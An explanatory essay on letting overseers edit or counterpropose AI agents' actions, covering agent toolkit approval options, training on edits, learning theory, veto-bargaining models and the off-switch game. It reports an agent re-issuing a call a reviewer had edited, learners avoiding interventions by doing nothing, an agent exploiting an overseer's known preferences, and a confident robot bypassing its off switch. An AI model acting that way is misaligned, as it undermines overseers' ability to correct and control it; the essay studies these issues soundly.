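# Editing and counterproposals in AI oversight

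## What an overseer can do besides accept or reject

People who deploy AI systems often have an overseer check what a system proposes before it takes effect. The proposal may be an action, a plan, a forecast or a text. The overseer, who is a person or sometimes a second AI model, decides what happens to it. In the simplest arrangement, called binary review, the overseer can only accept or reject the whole proposal.

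Many proposals are partly sound and partly unsound, and binary review suits these poorly. If one line of a forty-line plan is bad, an overseer who can only accept or reject the plan must either let that line through or throw out the other thirty-nine. This problem explains the interest in letting overseers edit proposals. Designers of mixed-initiative systems, in which the person and the machine can each start, change or take over parts of a task, had the idea well before today's AI agents.

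In current usage, an agent is a language model connected to tools such as a mail program, a database, or a file system. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, which gives the tool's name and its arguments, such as the recipients and text of an email. The surrounding software runs the tool and returns the result to the model as text. Because this software receives the call before the tool runs, it can hold the call until an overseer decides what to do.

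### One email, five responses

Suppose a shop's agent proposes to email 240 customers a 20% discount valid for 30 days.

If the overseer approves, the emails go out as written. The agent receives the mailing tool's ordinary result, such as a count of 240 messages sent, with no sign that anyone reviewed the emails.

If the overseer rejects the email, it doesn't go out. If the overseer gives no reason, the agent can't tell whether the problem is the discount, the length of the offer, the list of customers or the whole idea. If the overseer explains that 20% is too generous for people who bought something last week, the agent can drop those people from the list or lower the figure. The agent still has to write the new version, though, and the overseer still has to review it.

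A partial edit avoids that second round. The overseer changes only the duration, from 30 days to 45, and 240 customers get a 20% discount valid for 45 days. The agent receives the result of the call that ran. Depending on the software, it may also be told about the change.

Narrowing is an edit that only reduces what the proposal would do. The overseer might cut the list to the 60 customers who have not ordered for a year, and the agent would get back a count of 60. The change from 30 days to 45 would not qualify, since it extends the offer. The restriction is useful because a narrowed proposal stays within what the agent asked for. Someone with the authority to approve 240 emails presumably has the authority to approve 60 of them, and a program can check that the proposal was narrowed by comparing the two numbers. A narrowed proposal can still be bad, for example if the 60 emails contain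 a broken link.

In a counterproposal, the overseer replaces the agent's proposed action with a different one, such as a short survey asking the 240 customers why they stopped buying. If the software can run the survey directly, the agent receives the result of an action it never proposed. If the software can only send the idea to the agent as a message, the counterproposal becomes a rejection with an unusually detailed reason, and the agent has to write the survey itself.

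### What agent software allows

LangChain's *Human-in-the-loop*, a documentation page for a toolkit for building agents, defines four decisions: approve, edit, reject and respond. With "respond", the tool does not run, and the model receives the reviewer's words as a successful tool result. The option is mainly for tools that exist to ask a person something, but in one sample answer a reviewer reports having saved a file by hand. LangChain warns developers against using "respond" to refuse an action, because the model would treat the refusal as a success.

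The developer chooses which decisions each tool allows. In LangChain's sample code, the reviewer can make any of the four decisions on a file write but can only approve or reject a database command. How much the reviewer can edit depends on the mode. In "per-call" mode, which pauses for each tool call separately, an edit must keep the same tool and supply arguments of the right form. In "batched" mode, which gathers the calls from one turn of the model and is still the default, the reviewer can also switch to another tool. For the discount email, the reviewer could change the recipient list in either mode, but could replace the mailing tool with a survey tool only in batched mode.

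Anthropic's *Handle approvals and user input*, a guide for developers who build agents on its Claude models, lists six responses: approve, approve with changes, approve and remember, reject, suggest an alternative, and redirect entirely. The first five return either "allow" or "deny". Approving with changes returns "allow" with altered input, and suggesting an alternative returns "deny" with guidance in the message. In the guide's example, Claude asks to delete some files, and the reply explains that the user would rather compress them into an archive. Claude then decides how to proceed, so a counterproposal made this way is advice. Anthropic still listed the same six responses in November 2026.

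Other kits differ on whether a reviewer may change the arguments. Pydantic's *Deferred Tools* describes approvals that include replacement arguments, which then go through the same validity checks as the model's own. deepset's *Human-in-the-Loop*, which documents the Haystack kit, lists confirm, reject and modify as options. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* describes only approval and rejection. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, on the JavaScript version of its kit, adds an optional message to the model when the reviewer rejects. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* shows approval, and rejection with a reason. Its sample table for logging decisions accepts only "approved" and "rejected", so a company that copied the table could not use it to record that a reviewer had edited the arguments.

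Google's *Get action confirmation for ADK Tools* provides the clearest case of narrowing. The kit it describes offers both yes-or-no confirmation and a form with structured answers. In the sample code, an agent requests days off for an employee, a manager replies with a number of approved days, and the code grants whichever number is smaller. If the request is for 5 days, an answer of 3 grants 3 and an answer of 8 grants 5. Zero counts as a rejection. The agent receives the number granted. The same rule would let a manager cut the discount email's recipients from 240 to 60, but would ignore an attempt to raise them to 300.

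All of these kits wait for a decision on a single call. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) proposes a more ambitious design. Its overseer is primarily a policy engine, a program that applies a company's rules at every stage of the agent's work and can refer a decision to a person. Tallam objects to engines that can only allow or deny, because indiscriminate blocking makes an agent useless and indiscriminate permission makes it unsafe. The proposed engine has six operations. Four of them, *pause*, *escalate*, *defer* and *rollback*, change when a step happens, who decides on it, or whether it stays done. The other two affect the step's content. *Modify* rewrites a plan or a set of arguments, and *narrow* reduces the agent's permissions, so that the mailing tool could reach only 60 addresses whatever list the agent supplied. Tallam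 supports the scheme with structural arguments and measurements of the engine's core, and leaves a full trial with a live agent to later work.

### Silent and disclosed edits

After an overseer changes a proposal, someone has to decide what the agent's record of the conversation will contain, because the model uses that record to choose its next step.

One option is to disclose the edit. In per-call mode, LangChain by default puts a note before the tool's result. The note says that a human reviewer replaced the call, that the change was intentional and authorized, and what ran instead. It also includes the instruction "Do not re-issue your original call." Developers can reword the note or turn it off. In the JavaScript version, they have to select per-call mode to get the note.

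The opposite choice is to give the agent the edited version as if it were the agent's own. Under Tallam's definition of Modify, the agent gets the modified action back "as if it had been the original". In Tallam's example, the engine swaps a sensitive identifier for a harmless token, and the agent reasons with the token from then on. Not telling the agent makes sense here because the aim is to keep the raw identifier out of later steps. Anthropic's kit also didn't tell the agent about edits in May 2026, when Anthropic told developers that after a change Claude "sees the result but isn't told you changed anything".

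When LangChain's note is switched off in per-call mode, the record keeps the agent's original call next to the result of the edited one. If an overseer cut the discount mailing from 240 emails to 60, the agent would see its original call followed by a report of 60 sent. It could easily treat the other 180 as a fault and try again.

Rewriting the record does not remove this danger, because the user's original request is still in it. *Agent re-attempts original tool call after HumanInTheLoopMiddleware edit decision*, posted by the LangChain user lesong36, includes a transcript of one such case. The user had asked the agent to send an email with the subject "Test" and the body "Hello". The reviewer edited the call, and the software sent the edited email and recorded the edited call as the agent's own. The agent then issued a new call with the original subject and body. On lesong36's reading,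 the agent compared the result with the request and concluded that the task was still open. The reviewer had attached a message asking the agent to drop the original call, but that message does not appear in the transcript. This was one run with one small model, so it does not show how often agents do this. In response, zhangzhefang-github (2025), in *fix(langchain_v1): ensure HITL middleware edits persist correctly*, proposed five changes to the stored record and the guidance the model receives. LangChain's documentation still advises reviewers to edit conservatively, because a large change may lead the model to rethink its approach and run the tool several times.

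Whether an overseer discloses an edit also affects what people can learn from it later. If the only record shows the edited call as the agent's own, no one can tell from it that the overseer disagreed. Tallam's design avoids this by keeping a separate evidence record of each decision for auditors. A developer who hopes to train a model on overseers' edits needs a similar record that includes both the original and edited calls.

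### How an edit becomes training data

A note in the conversation can change what the agent does next in that conversation, but it doesn't change the model itself. For a lasting effect, developers have to train the model further by using examples to adjust its numerical weights.

A language model generates text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to every possible next token at each step. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), developers give the model an input and a target output, then adjust its weights to make the target more probable. An edited proposal is a ready-made target. For the discount email, the input would be the shop's instructions and customer data, and the target would be the version with 45 days. An approved proposal can also serve as a target, but a rejected one can't, since it shows only what to avoid. SFT is weaker when edits are small,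 because the training counts the changed "45" no more heavily than the greeting, which the overseer didn't edit.

The other common format is the preference pair, which consists of two outputs for the same input and a label marking the better one. Every edit produces such a pair without extra labeling, with the agent's draft as the worse output and the overseer's version as the better. A single yes or no labels only one output, so it yields a pair only if the agent tries again and the overseer accepts the new attempt.

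Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a method for training on these pairs. It raises the model's probability of the preferred output relative to the other one, measuring both against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. Let A be the change in the logarithm of the preferred output's probability since training began, and B the same quantity for the other output. For each pair the training tries to reduce

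loss = −log σ(β(A − B)),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant that the developer sets. At the start A and B are both zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls as the gap between A and B widens. Only the gap counts, so the preferred output can even become less probable, provided the other one loses ground faster. When the pair comes from a small edit, all the text before the first change is identical in both versions and cancels out of A − B, which puts the weight of the lesson on the change and what follows it.

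Both methods assume that the overseer's version is better. Sometimes it is merely different, or it relies on facts the model didn't have. If the overseer extended the offer because the warehouse had flooded that morning, a model trained on the edit may learn to prefer 45-day discounts even when there is no reason for them.

### Teaching and catching

Two claims in favor of editing need separate tests. One is that edits teach an AI system more than verdicts do. The other is that overseers who can edit catch more errors than those who can only accept or reject.

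A verdict carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a yes-or-no question, whereas an edit can carry many. Learning theory makes this comparison exact under stated assumptions. But it covers only what the overseer writes down, and being able to edit does not by itself make the overseer notice more. Editing might help if looking for something to improve makes people read more closely. It might also make them notice less, because someone adjusting a draft has already accepted its basic approach, and anchoring, the pull of a first suggestion on later judgment, can persist even when the suggestion is wrong.

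Suppose that 12 of the 240 customers had opted out of marketing. An overseer who changes 30 days to 45 but misses the opt-outs produces an informative preference pair and lets 12 improper emails go out. The mistake can also affect later proposals, because the edited version goes into the training data as the better output, and SFT on it would train the model to write to those 12 customers again. An overseer who can only accept or reject, and who rejects the proposal because of the opt-outs, prevents the harm but, without a stated reason, teaches the system very little.

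## How much an edit can tell a learner

A verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when approval and rejection are equally likely. Most verdicts carry less. If an overseer approves 95% of proposals, a verdict carries about 0.29 bits on average, because most verdicts can be guessed in advance.

Suppose a proposal has five fields and the overseer can change any one of them to one of 100 other values. That makes 500 possible edits. If all are equally likely, an edit carries log2(500), or about 9 bits of information, of which 2.3 come from which field the overseer changed and 6.6 from the new value. Predictable edits carry less. If nine edits in ten are the same change from 30 days to 45, and the other possible edits are equally likely, the average falls to about 1.4 bits.

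In principle, nine yes-or-no questions could also identify one version out of 500, because each answer can halve the remaining options. But in binary review, the learner (the program that adjusts to the feedback) can propose only one complete version at a time, and a rejection without a reason rules out only that version. If just one of the 500 is acceptable, finding it takes about 250 attempts on average, and the first verdict carries about 0.02 bits of information.

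These counts are upper limits on how much an edit can teach. *From Human Corrections to Learned Segmentations* (Sporring, 2026) reviews how people correct programs that label the parts of an image. It separates information about what the person wants from everything else that makes a correction hard to predict. An overseer who switches at random between "Hello" and "Hi" makes edits that are hard to predict but teach nothing about what the overseer wants.

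Information about what the person wants may not improve the next proposal much. One of Sporring's examples has two images with two pixels each. In the first image, the program has one pixel right and is badly wrong about the other. It is uncertain about both pixels in the second. If the teacher labels the second image, the program gets 2 bits and its average error falls from 1.25 to 0.75. If the teacher labels the first image instead, the program gets only 1 bit, because one label repeats what it already had, but its average error falls to 0.5 because the other label corrects a confident mistake.

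### Learning from a better draft

An overseer who fixes one line of an email rarely produces the best possible email. Shivaswamy and Joachims (2012), in *Online Structured Prediction via Coactive Learning*, developed a theory of learning from such partial improvements. In each round of coactive learning, the learner presents an output and the user returns a better one, which need not be the best available, and never gives a score. The user might correct a few sentences of a machine translation, or rent a different film from the one a website recommended.

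The theory assumes that each draft has some utility U to the user, which the learner can't observe. The regret in a round is the utility of the best possible draft minus the utility of the one presented. Feedback is α-informative if

U(edit) − U(draft) ≥ α × (U(best) − U(draft)) − ξ.

Here α, a number above 0 and up to 1, is the share of the possible improvement that the user's edit achieves. The slack ξ, which is zero or more, measures how far a particular edit falls short of that share. If the draft is worth 40 and the best version 100, an edit worth 70 meets the condition at α = 0.5 with no slack, while an edit worth 55 needs a slack of 15.

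The basic algorithm, the preference perceptron, describes every draft by a list of numbers φ, its features. It then works as follows:

1. Start with a list of weights w, all zero.
2. Score each possible draft by multiplying its features by the weights and adding up the results. Present the draft with the highest score.
3. Receive the user's version.
4. Add φ(edit) − φ(draft) to w, and return to step 2 for the next situation.

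The shop's discount email has two features, the discount (0.20) and the length of the offer in hundreds of days (0.30). When the overseer changes 30 days to 45, the feature lists differ by (0, 0.15), so the weight on length rises by 0.15 and the weight on the discount doesn't change. With only these two features, the learner could represent a preference for longer or shorter offers but not an ideal length of 45 days, which would need its own feature.

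Shivaswamy and Joachims assume that the user's real utility also has this form, with unknown weights w*. They prove that after T rounds

average regret ≤ (sum of all ξ) / (αT) + 2R‖w*‖ / (α√T),

where R is a limit on the length of any feature list and ‖w*‖ is the length of w*. Set both to 1, so that utilities run from −1 to 1 and the regret in a round can't exceed 2. With no slack and T = 10,000, the bound is 0.04 at α = 0.5 and 0.2 at α = 0.1. A user with α = 0.1 would need 250,000 rounds to bring the guarantee down to 0.04. The algorithm itself never needs to know α.

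The proof bounds the total improvement the user's edits can supply. The learner always presents the draft that scores highest under its current weights, so an edit can never score higher under those weights. Each update therefore adds at most 4R² to the squared length of w, and after T rounds the length of w is at most 2R√T. The dot product of w and w* equals the total utility the edits have added, so that total can't exceed 2R‖w*‖√T. Since every edit recovers at least a share α of the regret, apart from slack, the total regret can't exceed this bound divided by α, again apart from slack.

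Shivaswamy and Joachims also prove that no coactive algorithm can guarantee regret that shrinks faster than 1/√T, even if every edit is the best possible one. In their construction, every round involves a new direction in feature space, so nothing learned in one round helps in the next. The learner is wrong every time, and its average regret is 2/√T, which equals the upper bound at α = 1. Better edits can improve the constant in the guarantee, but a faster rate requires another assumption about how situations resemble one another.

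Neither result shows that edits work better than verdicts. The theory doesn't include a learner that receives only verdicts. The construction behind the lower bound has only two possible outputs, so a rejection would identify the right one as well as an edit would. The argument for edits has to rest on problems with many possible outputs, where an edit can carry more bits than a verdict.

Shivaswamy and Joachims tested whether ordinary behavior can supply such feedback, using records of 16 students searching with Google. They moved the results each student clicked to the top of the list, then used assessors' relevance judgments to compare the new ranking with the original. The new ranking was better for about 60% of queries and worse for about 10%. In simulations on a web-search dataset, users with α = 1 produced lower regret than users with α = 0.1, but the difference was much smaller than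 the factor of ten in the bound. The condition sets only a minimum, and many of the simulated edits far exceeded it.

The theorem depends on fixed features and linear scores, so it doesn't apply directly to language models. *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) develops a separate theory for them.

### Experts who make only small repairs

Some problems are too hard for anyone to find the best answer, or even one known to be within a given fraction of the best. A dispatcher may see that swapping two stretches of a delivery route makes it shorter, without knowing how far it is from the shortest route. *Coactive Learning for Locally Optimal Problem Solving* (Goetschalckx, Fern and Tadepalli, 2014) extended coactive learning to such experts. The expert makes small changes one at a time, each raising utility by at least κ, and stops when no such change remains. The learner tries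 to reduce the number of changes the expert makes.

If utility is again linear and the expert makes no errors, the ordinary perceptron requires at most 2R‖w*‖/(κ√T) changes per problem on average. A cost-sensitive version multiplies each update by the number of changes the expert had to make. Its bound is 4R²‖w*‖²/(κ²T), which falls much faster as T grows. The total number of changes is therefore at most 4R²‖w*‖²/κ², however many problems arrive. With R = ‖w*‖ = 1 and κ = 0.1, the limit is 400 changes in total. Over 10,000 problems, that is at most 0.04 changes per problem on average, compared with 0.2 for the ordinary perceptron.

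Because the assumption is weaker, a low count means only that the expert has stopped finding repairs worth making. The solutions may still be far from the best possible, since a route can be much too long even when no small swap would shorten it.

Goetschalckx and colleagues tested the algorithms with simulated experts on path planning, delivery routes for one or several travelers, and search rankings. In some tests the expert had access to a feature that was hidden from the learner, as when a shop's overseer knows about a flooded warehouse. The cost-sensitive version did best in most settings, but the ordinary perceptron did better on the search rankings, perhaps because the first few problems needed so many changes that they shifted the weights too much. Limiting the expert to between 5 and 15 changes per problem nearly eliminated the difference. A method that adjusted its weights to exactly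 fit each new edit did poorly when the data were noisy.

### Edits as choices from a set of options

Coactive learning uses only the fact that the edit is better than the draft. An overseer who types "45" could also have typed "60", and that is evidence too. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, give a general way to use it. They treat any response to a machine as a choice from a set of options, made by a person who usually, but not always, picks the better one. Let r be a reward function, which assigns a number to every outcome according to how much the person wants it. Then

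P(choice | r) = exp(β × r(choice)) / sum of exp(β × r(option)) over all the options.

The constant β describes how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 the choice is random, and at very high β the person almost never errs. To learn from a choice, a program multiplies its earlier probability for each candidate r by the probability of that choice given r, then rescales the results to add up to 1.

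Different kinds of feedback give a person different options to choose from. In a comparison, the options are the two outcomes shown. When someone pushes a robot's arm to correct it, the options are all the pushes the person could have made, and the program has to work out what movement each push would have led to. In a shutdown, the options are to switch the machine off or let it carry on.

The discount email shows how much the options matter. Suppose the agent proposes 30 days and the ideal length is 30, 45 or 60, each with probability one third. The reward is 0 for the ideal length, −2 for a length 15 days off, −4 for a length 30 days off, and −2 for stopping the email, and β is 1. If the overseer could have chosen any of the three lengths and changes 30 to 45, the probability of that choice is 0.787 when the ideal is 45 and 0.117 when it is 30 or 60. Rescaling these to sum to 1 gives a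 77% probability that the ideal is 45 days and 11% for each of the other lengths. The table gives the same calculation for other responses.

| Response | Options assumed | Ideal is 30 | Ideal is 45 | Ideal is 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes 30 to 45 | 30, 45 or 60 days | 11% | 77% | 11% |
| Changes 30 to 45 | 30 or 45 days | 6% | 47% | 47% |
| Stops the email | stop, or send with 30 days | 8% | 33% | 59% |
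| Does nothing | stop, or send with 30 days | 59% | 33% | 8% |

Stopping the email makes 60 days the most likely ideal, because 60 is furthest from the draft. If the overseer wanted 45, the learner's best guess is now too high. The second row treats the edit as a preference pair, with 45 days better than 30. This is evidence against 30, but it can't distinguish 45 from 60. A developer who stores edits only as preference pairs therefore loses the edit's evidence for 45 over 60.

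An overseer's choice of response can also be evidence. Jeon and colleagues point out that someone who switches a robot off has also decided not to correct it. By the same reasoning, if an overseer could have edited the email but rejected it instead, a small change probably wouldn't have been enough.

*Learning Online from Corrective Feedback* (Schmittle, Choudhury and Srinivasa, 2021) gives some support, from simulations, to the idea that richer responses teach faster. The learner steered a small simulated car through three houses, choosing among 64 short paths at each step. A programmed teacher either named the path it wanted, which can carry up to 6 bits of information, or said which of two paths it preferred, which carries at most one. Naming the path consistently took the fewest corrections. But the teacher could score every path exactly, and counting corrections ignores how much harder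 it may be for a person to name the best of 64 paths than to compare two. A principled comparison of effort would need human teachers, and experiments in which people correct robots are a separate body of work.

### What unedited text means

Most edits leave most of the proposal unchanged. If an overseer changes 30 days to 45 but leaves the list of 240 customers as it was, they may have checked the list and approved it, seen a problem too small to fix, or never looked at it.

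In the last row of the table, doing nothing counts as a choice and raises the probability that 30 days is ideal from 33% to 59%. That calculation assumes the overseer read the line. If the overseer reads it three times in ten and otherwise lets it through, the same silence raises the probability only to 38%. A learner that uses the 59% figure in that case treats inattention as agreement, and it will repeat the error every time the line goes unread.

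In *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021) studied a general form of this mistake, in which the program is wrong about which options the person considered. They give the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a bright packet because they didn't notice the cheaper ones on the shelf. A robot that assumes the shopper compared both will conclude that the shopper likes bright packets and high prices. An overseer who never opened the customer list is in the same position as the shopper, because they never considered removing the 12 people who had opted out.

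They tested the effect with simulated people who demonstrated routes across a grid. In randomized trials the median loss was zero, and for some kinds of mismatch they proved that the expected loss is zero, because harmful and helpful errors cancel. But some cases were very bad. In one test, the simulated person considered only routes that ended at the goal, which excluded a safe route that avoided the lava by stopping elsewhere. The robot assumed that the person had considered the safe route and rejected it, so it reached badly wrong conclusions about what the person wanted. In the most extreme cases, a robot can infer the opposite of the truth. The trials used demonstrations, not edits, but Jeon and colleagues apply the same calculation to both.

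The preference perceptron avoids part of the problem. Features that the overseer leaves alone cancel out of the update, so leaving a feature unchanged counts neither for nor against it. But the algorithm's guarantee is weaker when the overseer leaves flaws uncorrected. Suppose the short duration accounts for a tenth of the utility that the draft lacks and the opt-outs account for the rest. An overseer who fixes only the duration has α = 0.1. If the overseer changes nothing in a bad draft, the slack has to cover the whole shortfall, and the theorem puts no useful limit on the regret for that round.

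Dasgupta and Luby (2017), in *Learning from partial correction*, build the same caution into their model. An expert sees a proposal with c parts and either accepts all of it or corrects one part that is wrong. After a correction, the learner draws no conclusion about the other parts. They prove that the number of rounds needed to get the error rate down to ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, is at most proportional to

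(c/ε) × log(|H|/δ),

where |H| is the number of rules the learner is choosing among. The guarantee holds however the expert picks which error to fix, even if the expert is trying to be unhelpful. For five fields, 1,000 candidate rules, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, their formula gives about 2,000 rounds.

The expert's choice of what to correct still affects how fast the learner improves within that limit. In one of Dasgupta and Luby's examples, the learner has to find a cutoff on a line and the expert always corrects the most glaring error. Those errors are the furthest from the cutoff and give the least information about where it lies. With 40 points on display, halving the error this way takes 20 rounds, whereas a few corrections at random points would be enough. When the expert accepts a proposal in their model, the learner records all c parts as correct, so an expert who approves without reading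 would give it c unchecked labels.

Silence causes a different problem when a learner is trained to avoid corrections. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) analyzes learners whose only training signal is a penalty each time a supervisor stops them. If the supervisor stops every action that differs from the best one, only the best behavior avoids the penalty, but many bad behaviors also avoid it when the supervisor stops only a few disasters. In the paper's example, a supervisor stops a simulated landing craft whenever it descends too fast near the ground, and the craft learns to stay in the air. An email agent could similarly avoid edits by proposing nothing.

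Their remedy is to keep the learner close to how it behaved before the corrections began, because its earlier training gave it some knowledge of the task. They prove that a learner trained this way gets stopped no more often than before. In their tests it also improved at the task under a wide range of supervisors, including ones who rarely stepped in. The method can't supply knowledge that neither the earlier training nor the supervisor provides.

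Overseers also differ in how bad something has to be before they act. Schmittle and colleagues varied this threshold in their simulated teacher. With a low threshold the car learned to keep away from stairs and chairs. With the highest threshold it only followed the marked path, because the teacher stopped correcting it before it had learned to avoid those obstacles. Their algorithm makes no update when the teacher is silent, so the car learned nothing further, but the silence didn't reinforce its existing behavior either.

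The timing of interventions also limits what a learner can infer from them. *Q-OIL* (2026) examines records of people taking control from a machine and finds that they step in after progress has stalled or reversed, not in response to a single bad action. The absence of a correction at one step is therefore weak evidence about that step. *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2026) notes that some earlier methods count every moment without an intervention as good enough, and that average drivers don't intervene consistently. *MILE* (2025) proposes to model when and why people intervene, so that a learner can decide how much weight to give the absence of an intervention.

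Such a model needs data that ordinary edit records lack. Sporring puts the difficulty in one equation. If overseers mark only genuine errors, then

share of parts marked = share of parts that are wrong × chance that the overseer marks a wrong part.

If overseers change 6% of the lines they receive, it may be that 6% are wrong and they catch every one, or that 60% are wrong and they catch one in ten. The record of edits looks the same in both cases. A log can show that a line appeared on the screen, but Sporring points out that displaying a line doesn't mean anyone inspected it, and that leaving it uncorrected doesn't mean anyone accepted it.

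One way to get more data is to ask for approval explicitly. In *Learning Manner of Execution from Partial Corrections* (2023), the teacher either corrects the learner or says "yes", so approval is distinct from silence. A person can still say yes without looking, and there is evidence that reviewers skip text. Sporring proposes having someone independently check a random sample of the parts that overseers saw and left alone. If overseers change 6% of lines and the check finds errors in 6% of the rest, then about 12% of lines were originally wrong and the overseers caught roughly half of them. A learner could then give an unedited line a 94% chance of being right, if the checkers are reliable.

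## What the right to amend changes in models of proposal and veto

The right to edit can change an outcome even if the agent never learns from the edits, because an agent that expects edits may propose something different. Political scientists and economists studied this effect in legislatures, public budgets and firms long before anyone applied it to AI. Most of their models assume that the proposer and the overseer want different things.

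### The power of the only offer

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models local budgets that an official proposes and voters accept or reject in a single vote. If they reject the budget, spending returns to a level fixed by law. The official, called the agenda setter, wants to spend as much as possible and knows exactly what the voters will accept. The voters can't propose a budget of their own.

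Suppose there is one overseer and outcomes are points on a line. The status quo is at −4, the overseer's ideal is at 0, the proposer's is at 10, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own ideal. Rejecting a proposal keeps the status quo, so the overseer accepts anything between −4 and 4. The proposer offers just under 4, and the overseer accepts, though this is barely better for it than the status quo. If the overseer can freely amend the offer, the outcome is 0.

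A worse status quo strengthens the proposer. If the status quo is at −8, the proposer can get almost 8, and if it is at −12, the proposer gets its full 10. Romer and Rosenthal therefore warned that "zero-base" budgeting, which makes agencies justify their whole budget from scratch, could raise spending. Legislators who can't let an important program fall to zero will accept a large budget to save it.

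The discount email has the same structure if the agent wants a 30% discount, the overseer thinks 10% is right, and rejection means no discount. The agent can get almost 20% under binary review, while the overseer gets 10% if edits are allowed. But the overseer would also get 10% under binary review if rejecting the email automatically sent a standard 10% offer. *Veto-Based Delegation* (Mylovanov, 2004) proves more generally that, when the agent has private information and no money changes hands, an overseer who chooses the default well can use a veto alone to achieve any outcome compatible with the agent's incentives.

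A proposer that doesn't know the overseer's ideal has less power. *Delegation in Veto Bargaining* (Kartik, Kleiner and Van Weelden, 2020) lets such a proposer offer a menu, from which the overseer picks one option or rejects them all. Under some conditions, the proposer does best by offering everything between the status quo and its own ideal. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer's ideal discount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 30%, and the agent's loss is the squared difference between the final discount and 30. Its best single offer is 20%, which the overseer rejects one time in three, for an average loss of 367. If the agent lets the overseer choose any discount from 0 to 30%, the agent's average loss falls to 300 and the overseer always gets its own ideal discount.

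The proposer doesn't always gain by being so generous. If its loss is proportional to distance and higher ideals are more likely than lower ones, it does best to offer only its own ideal. If it knows the overseer's ideal exactly, the model reduces to Romer and Rosenthal's. An agent with its own goals could therefore learn an overseer's ideal from past edits and use that knowledge if the overseer later went back to binary review.

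### When barring amendments helps the overseer

The case for amendment is weaker when the proposer knows something the overseer doesn't. The US House of Representatives often adopts closed rules, which bar it from amending a committee's bill, even though a majority could insist on open rules, which allow any amendment. Gilligan and Krehbiel (1987) asked why in *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees*.

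In the model, the result of a policy is the policy plus a random number ω between 0 and 1. The full House, or "floor", wants a result of 0, and the committee wants a result of c, which is above 0. Each side's loss is the squared distance from the result it wants. The committee can learn ω before it writes the bill, but doing so adds to its loss. The floor knows whether the committee learned ω but not the value of ω.

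Under an open rule, a floor that knew ω would set the policy at −ω and get an outcome of exactly 0. The committee wants an outcome nearer c, so it has a reason to make ω look smaller than it is, which would lead the floor to subtract too little. The floor anticipates this, so it can learn from the bill only which broad range ω falls in.

Under a closed rule, the floor must choose between the bill and the status quo. When ω is unusually high or low, the committee proposes a policy that results in exactly c, and the floor accepts because the status quo would be worse. The floor can work out ω from these bills. For intermediate values of ω, the bill is again ambiguous. Overall, the floor faces less uncertainty, but the average result is c instead of 0.

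The table applies their formulas to a committee that has learned ω, with the status quo at −0.5. The last row adds the case in which the committee makes the decision itself. All figures are the floor's losses, in thousandths. With no information about ω, the floor would lose 83.

| Rule | c = 0.05 | c = 0.10 | c = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open (floor can amend) | 15.9 | 30.8 | 43.3 |
| Closed (floor accepts or rejects) | 3.2 | 15.3 | 40.5 |
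| Delegation (committee decides) | 2.5 | 10.0 | 22.5 |

A closed rule also gives the committee more reason to do the research. At c = 0.10, the committee will give up as much as 52.5 thousandths for the information under an open rule and 88 under a closed one. If it has to give up 70, it does the research only under the closed rule, so the floor loses 15.3 under that rule and 83 under the open one.

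The closed rule's advantage disappears as the two sides' goals diverge. Above about c = 0.16, the closed rule helps the floor only if the committee would otherwise skip the research, and when the disagreement is large enough, the open rule is always at least as good. The floor also has to commit in advance not to amend, because once it has inferred ω from a bill, it would rather amend the bill to get 0. The House makes this commitment by giving procedural powers to the Speaker and the Rules Committee. Agent software can make it with a setting that lets reviewers only approve or reject a given tool's calls.

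*Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) compares delegation with communication, in which a better-informed agent gives advice and the principal (the person the agent works for) decides. The principal does better to delegate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty. The numbers for delegation in Gilligan and Krehbiel's setting fit this result. At c = 0.3, the floor would lose 90 by delegating, more than it would lose by ignoring the committee. Dessein also finds that keeping a veto typically makes the principal worse off than full delegation, unless the conflict is extreme.

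*Delegation versus Veto in organizational games of strategic communication* presents a model in which a veto beats delegation at any feasible level of disagreement. This holds if low-quality projects are common enough and the veto deters the agent from proposing ones it would otherwise have carried out. A log of approvals and rejections would not show this benefit, because the agent never submits those proposals. *Transfer of Authority within Bureaucracy* finds another exception to Dessein's result. When an intermediary with the opposite bias filters the agent's advice, delegation does worse than communication over some range of disagreement.

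### A machine with an off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models binary review of a machine's action without assuming a conflict of interest. A robot tries to maximize a human's utility but is unsure what the human wants. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. Acting at once stands for any way of bypassing the human, including disabling the switch.

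Suppose the robot thinks an action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the human knows which case holds and chooses correctly, waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the good action and stops the bad one. The robot therefore gains 4 by waiting. In general its gain is

E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0),

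where U is the action's value to the human, E is the average over the robot's beliefs, and π(U) is the probability that the human allows an action worth U. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the gain is never negative if the human is perfectly rational, and that it is positive whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

The robot defers because it learns something about U from the human's decision, and human error weakens that reason. In the example, if the human makes the wrong choice more than 40% of the time, the robot does better by acting at once. A robot that is certain the action is good gains nothing by waiting, so any chance of a mistaken shutdown makes it bypass the human. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) likewise finds that when the human is imperfectly rational, the robot will leave its off switch working only if it is uncertain.

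The original game doesn't let the human substitute another action. Suppose it did, and the human knew of an alternative worth 4. By the same arithmetic, waiting would be worth 7.6, because a bad proposal would lead to a gain of 4 instead of 0, so the robot would have more reason to defer. A perfectly rational human can ignore an unhelpful option, so the right to substitute never makes waiting worse.

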